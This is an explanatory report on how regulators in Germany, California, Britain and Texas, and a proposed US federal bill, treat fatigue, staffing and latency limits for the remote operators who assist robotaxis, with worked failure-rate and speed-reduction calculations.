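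The average hour has 8.3 failures per 1,000 requests, so the company can say that it keeps its promise. The rate is 20 per 1,000 for a near-worst claim, based on the hour at the 95th percentile, and 200 for a worst-case claim. The average also depends on whether the company calculates it over hours or requests. If a severe hour brings five times as many requests as any other, the average over requests is 15.7 failures per 1,000, nearly double the hourly average.

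An average over requests is right for estimating the total number of failures in a year, but it hides how they cluster. Several failures in one severe hour can leave an ambulance stuck behind a row of stopped cars, even if the yearly average is low. The 95th percentile represents routine strain better but ignores the most severe 1%. Worst-case claims are weak because a longer search can always find a worse hour.

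Limits solve this problem by setting a worst *permitted* condition, which a company can test. If the company reliably shrinks or suspends its service before severe hours begin, the worst permitted rate is 20 per 1,000. That rate still exceeds the promised 10 during strained hours, so the company has to add staff at those times or make a weaker promise.

Testers should try the limits together, with an agent in the ninth hour of a shift, a busy queue and a slow link, because nobody knows whether these effects add or multiply. They can use recorded scenes, which put no passenger at risk. About 150 test questions with no failures would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%. If the true rate is only slightly below 2%, testers will usually see a few failures and need many more questions.

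### Operator conditions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. To include operators, it would need a limit for each condition, evidence that the service works up to that limit, a live measurement and a planned response. Entries for an imaginary robotaxi service might look like this:

| Condition | Limit | Evidence | Live measurement | Response to a breach |
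|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 9 per shift | Audited answers, by hour of shift | Time since login | Another agent takes the next request |
| Staffing | 70% utilisation over ten minutes | Simulated surges | Handling times | Accept no new trips; call in staff |
| Response time | 95% of answers within 15 seconds | Request logs | Timestamps | Cars avoid places where they often need help |
| Latency | 250 ms each way for 99% of messages | Recorded scenes with added delay | Timestamps | Send requests to another centre |

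The safety case should also state how often the service stays within its limits. Otherwise a company could adopt strict limits, exceed them every Friday night and still have a formally valid claim.

Late answers and wrong answers need separate arguments. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody replies to a request, so staffing matters less to its argument about late answers. But a tired specialist can still give a wrong answer, and the truck's ability to pull over doesn't address that.

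A breach means the evidence no longer covers the situation, not that a crash is imminent. If one agent exceeds the limit on hours, a colleague can take over. A fleet-wide breach takes longer to end, as it did in San Francisco, so the company needs to stop accepting trips at a warning level below the limit, such as 60% utilisation. Repeated breaches suggest that staffing is too thin or the limit is unrealistic. Raising the limit without new tests would leave the competence claim unsupported.

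### Germany's limits on remote driving

Germany's transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Verkehr) set numerical limits and a graded response in its 2025 ordinance on remote driving, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge*. The ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. Companies can still use an older type of exemption until the end of 2026.

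Germany's ordinance on remote driving requires a remote driver to be in Germany, drive only one vehicle at a time and obey any applicable rules on driving and rest times. It also limits remotely driven vehicles to 80 km/h. EU rules normally allow nine hours of driving a day for heavy lorries, but they don't cover ordinary cars, so a remote driver of a car may face only general working-time law.

Its limit on delay is 200 milliseconds, which covers both the time from camera to screen and the time from the driver's controls to the vehicle's machinery. Above that, the driver must slow down so that the vehicle travels no further during the delay than it would have done in 200 milliseconds:

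new speed = current speed × 0.2 / delay in seconds.

At 50 km/h, a delay of 250 milliseconds requires the vehicle to slow to 40 km/h. If the delay continues, the calculation starts again from 40, which gives 32 and then about 26, so the vehicle gradually slows almost to a halt.

This is cautious compared with the research. At 300 milliseconds, the first step alone cuts speed from 50 km/h to 33, but by Neumeier's formula, slowing to 46 is enough to keep the same stopping distance. The 200-millisecond limit is also below the delays at which drivers in simulators clearly began to struggle. Some margin is reasonable because those drivers faced no real traffic, but a vehicle that keeps slowing down can be a hazard on a fast road.

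The ordinance also sets requirements for the driver's condition. Remote drivers take a breath test for alcohol before work, and equipment at the control station continuously checks that they are present and attentive. If a driver seems inattentive, the station gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't react, the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition. If the seat is empty, the vehicle stops without a warning. Remote driving may resume only after someone has found and fixed the cause.

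Under Germany's remote-driving ordinance, the authorities can add conditions to individual permits. The law firm commentary *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* (CMS) lists examples such as restricted operating times and extra control-station staff. These permit conditions do not apply to an agent who only responds to queries from a robotaxi, because the ordinance leaves Germany's separate law on autonomous driving unchanged.

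### California's rules for drivers and assistants

The driverless-vehicle rules that California adopted in April 2026 treat remote drivers and remote assistants differently, according to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. A company that uses remote drivers must describe how it assesses and reduces their fatigue. Remote drivers of vehicles over 10,000 pounds must follow the same hours-of-service limits as truck drivers. For interstate freight, those limits allow 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window.

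The rules require each remote assistant to have a valid driver's licence and training for the type of request, but they don't mention fatigue or limit hours. The company has to explain how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants to have available, though the state sets no minimum. These omissions leave a large gap because most robotaxi companies use only assistants. The California DMV's second revised draft of the rules for commercial services applied the same operator requirements to them.

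An application to test or deploy driverless vehicles must describe the company's safety case, including response times, average and maximum latency, and the tests that show the service can cope with that latency. This goes beyond the median latency that Waymo gave Markey. But the rules set no limit on latency, so a company with a latency of two seconds could comply if its explanation satisfied the DMV. Maximum latency is also a poor statistic because a single badly delayed message determines it. The delay that 99% of messages stay below would be more informative.

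The only firm response times concern emergencies. A company must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message. Staff who answer the calls must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so a call centre that only takes messages would not comply. Waymo has a specially trained US team for collisions and contact with the police, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

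In California, a company testing driverless cars must apply to the DMV before making any of seven kinds of change, such as driving in new areas, operating at different hours or raising the top speed by more than 15 mph. None of the seven covers longer shifts for the remote agents who help the cars, fewer agents or a new overseas centre, though the company must report significant changes to operator training.

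The DMV can respond to problems by reducing a company's fleet, area or operating hours, or by requiring a person in the vehicle. It lifts the restriction when the company submits data showing that it has fixed the problem. These powers would suit cases where a company repeatedly breaches an operator limit, but the DMV would need to set such limits or hold companies to their own.

### Britain, Texas and the federal bill

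Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing the organisations that oversee vehicles with no responsible driver inside. The Act sets no maximum shift, staffing ratio or latency and leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to ban remote driving from abroad, where British authorities would struggle to enforce the law.

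EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new Texas rules require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight after robotaxis blocked first responders. The 2025 state law behind the licensing requires vehicles to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if their automated system fails. It also requires that first responders be able to contact a support specialist whenever the vehicles are operating, but it sets no limits on that specialist's hours or workload.

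The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced the federal bill on 31 March 2026, when Markey had not yet introduced it. In the announcement, the office promised standards for operators' location, latency and qualifications, along with "robust reporting requirements", but gave no figures. It didn't mention hours or staffing ratios, although Markey asked the companies about both in his letters.

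| | Limit on hours | Response time | People per vehicle | Cap on latency | Reports on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since April 2026 with some parts phased in | Remote drivers of heavy vehicles only | 30 seconds, for emergency officials | No ratio | No; disclosure to the DMV | Some test-driver takeovers and vehicle retrievals; no help requests |
| Germany, remote driving only, until November 2030 | Existing driving and rest rules | None | One driver per vehicle | 200 ms, then lower speed | Takeovers inside the vehicle, emergency stops, link failures and near misses |
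| Britain, 2024 Act | None in the Act | None in the Act | None in the Act | None in the Act | Details left to regulations |
| Texas, 2025 law | None | None | None | None | None on help requests |
| Markey's bill, announced March 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Standard promised | Promised, without details |

No rule in force requires companies to report how often their robotaxis request help. Germany comes closest to requiring a full record of remote operation, because companies must log latency and bandwidth throughout every remote drive. For events such as a lost connection, they must also save data from ten seconds before the event to ten seconds after it and send it immediately to the federal vehicle authority. California's monthly reports on system failures during testing include "loss of communication" as a possible cause and give the exact time, so the DMV could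 check whether such failures cluster at certain hours.

### The industry guideline and the Waymo audit

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme linked to SAE International, published a best-practice guideline for remote assistance in 2023. Interiano writes that Aurora led the effort to create the guideline's definitions and conforms to the guideline. Under it, a remote assistant provides information or advice, and the automated system alone decides how to carry it out safely. The guideline also covers assistants' training and how they respond when a vehicle requests help. Interiano's summary mentions no maximum shift, staffing ratio or latency.

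The guideline usefully separates advice from remote driving, but defining assistants as unable to perform safety-critical functions can make their condition, including fatigue, seem less important to safety than it is. The agent in Novi gave only advice, and the car passed a school bus with its stop arms out.

TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit of Waymo used this guideline, and an outside auditor has less reason than Waymo to overlook a lapse in training or procedure. But the audit didn't measure agents' error rates, so it couldn't show how those rates change with hours, queue length or latency. It also covered only one site and didn't examine the shifts and connections at the others. If a major surge happens on one day a year, a five-day visit has about a 1.4% chance of including it. To support a conditional claim, an audit would need to sample agents' answers from every site and sort them by hours, queue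 length and latency.

### Fixed limits and measured performance

Markey's office favours enforceable federal standards, and objects that companies currently decide for themselves how much latency is dangerous. Fixed limits have the advantage of being easy to check. An inspector can use login records to check a nine-hour shift limit without knowing how the software works or trusting the company's analysis, and a city dispatcher can test the 30-second rule with a phone and a clock. The company also knows in advance what it has to do.

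But such limits may track risk poorly. A nine-hour limit applies equally to day and night shifts, and people differ greatly in how well they cope with lost sleep. A staffing ratio can be even more misleading. A cap of 50 vehicles per agent would probably not have prevented the backlog in San Francisco, because requests surged while the fleet stayed the same size. Monitoring utilisation and waiting time would have revealed the problem. A response-time limit could even increase risk if agents met it by looking less carefully.

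California mostly takes the other approach, asking companies to show that their own methods work. The California DMV says no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, so it doesn't prescribe one. This lets a company with better software use fewer agents, and lets the rules keep up as the technology changes. But a performance standard depends on the regulator's access to performance data, and the DMV receives a description of the evidence rather than all of it, because the full material can be long and highly technical. The public sees even less because the companies keep their intervention rates secret.

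Police reports provide some evidence outside companies' control. Since July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. But an officer can't see whether a remote agent advised the car.

US airlines must follow fixed limits on pilots' duty hours unless the regulator has approved a fatigue management system that is at least as safe. A similar rule for remote assistance could set default limits on shifts, utilisation and waiting times, and let a company exceed them if its audited error rates justified it. This would give companies that wanted flexibility a reason to share their data. The defaults would be partly guesswork at first, because nobody has published error rates for remote assistants by hour or workload.

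Germany's ordinance requires anyone who operates a remotely driven vehicle under it to commission independent research into the effects on traffic and on the remote driver, and into whether the rules are suitable. Interim reports are due every year, and a final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration. For vehicles registered before late 2027, the final report should arrive before the ordinance expires, in time to revise the 200-millisecond limit if it proves unsuitable.
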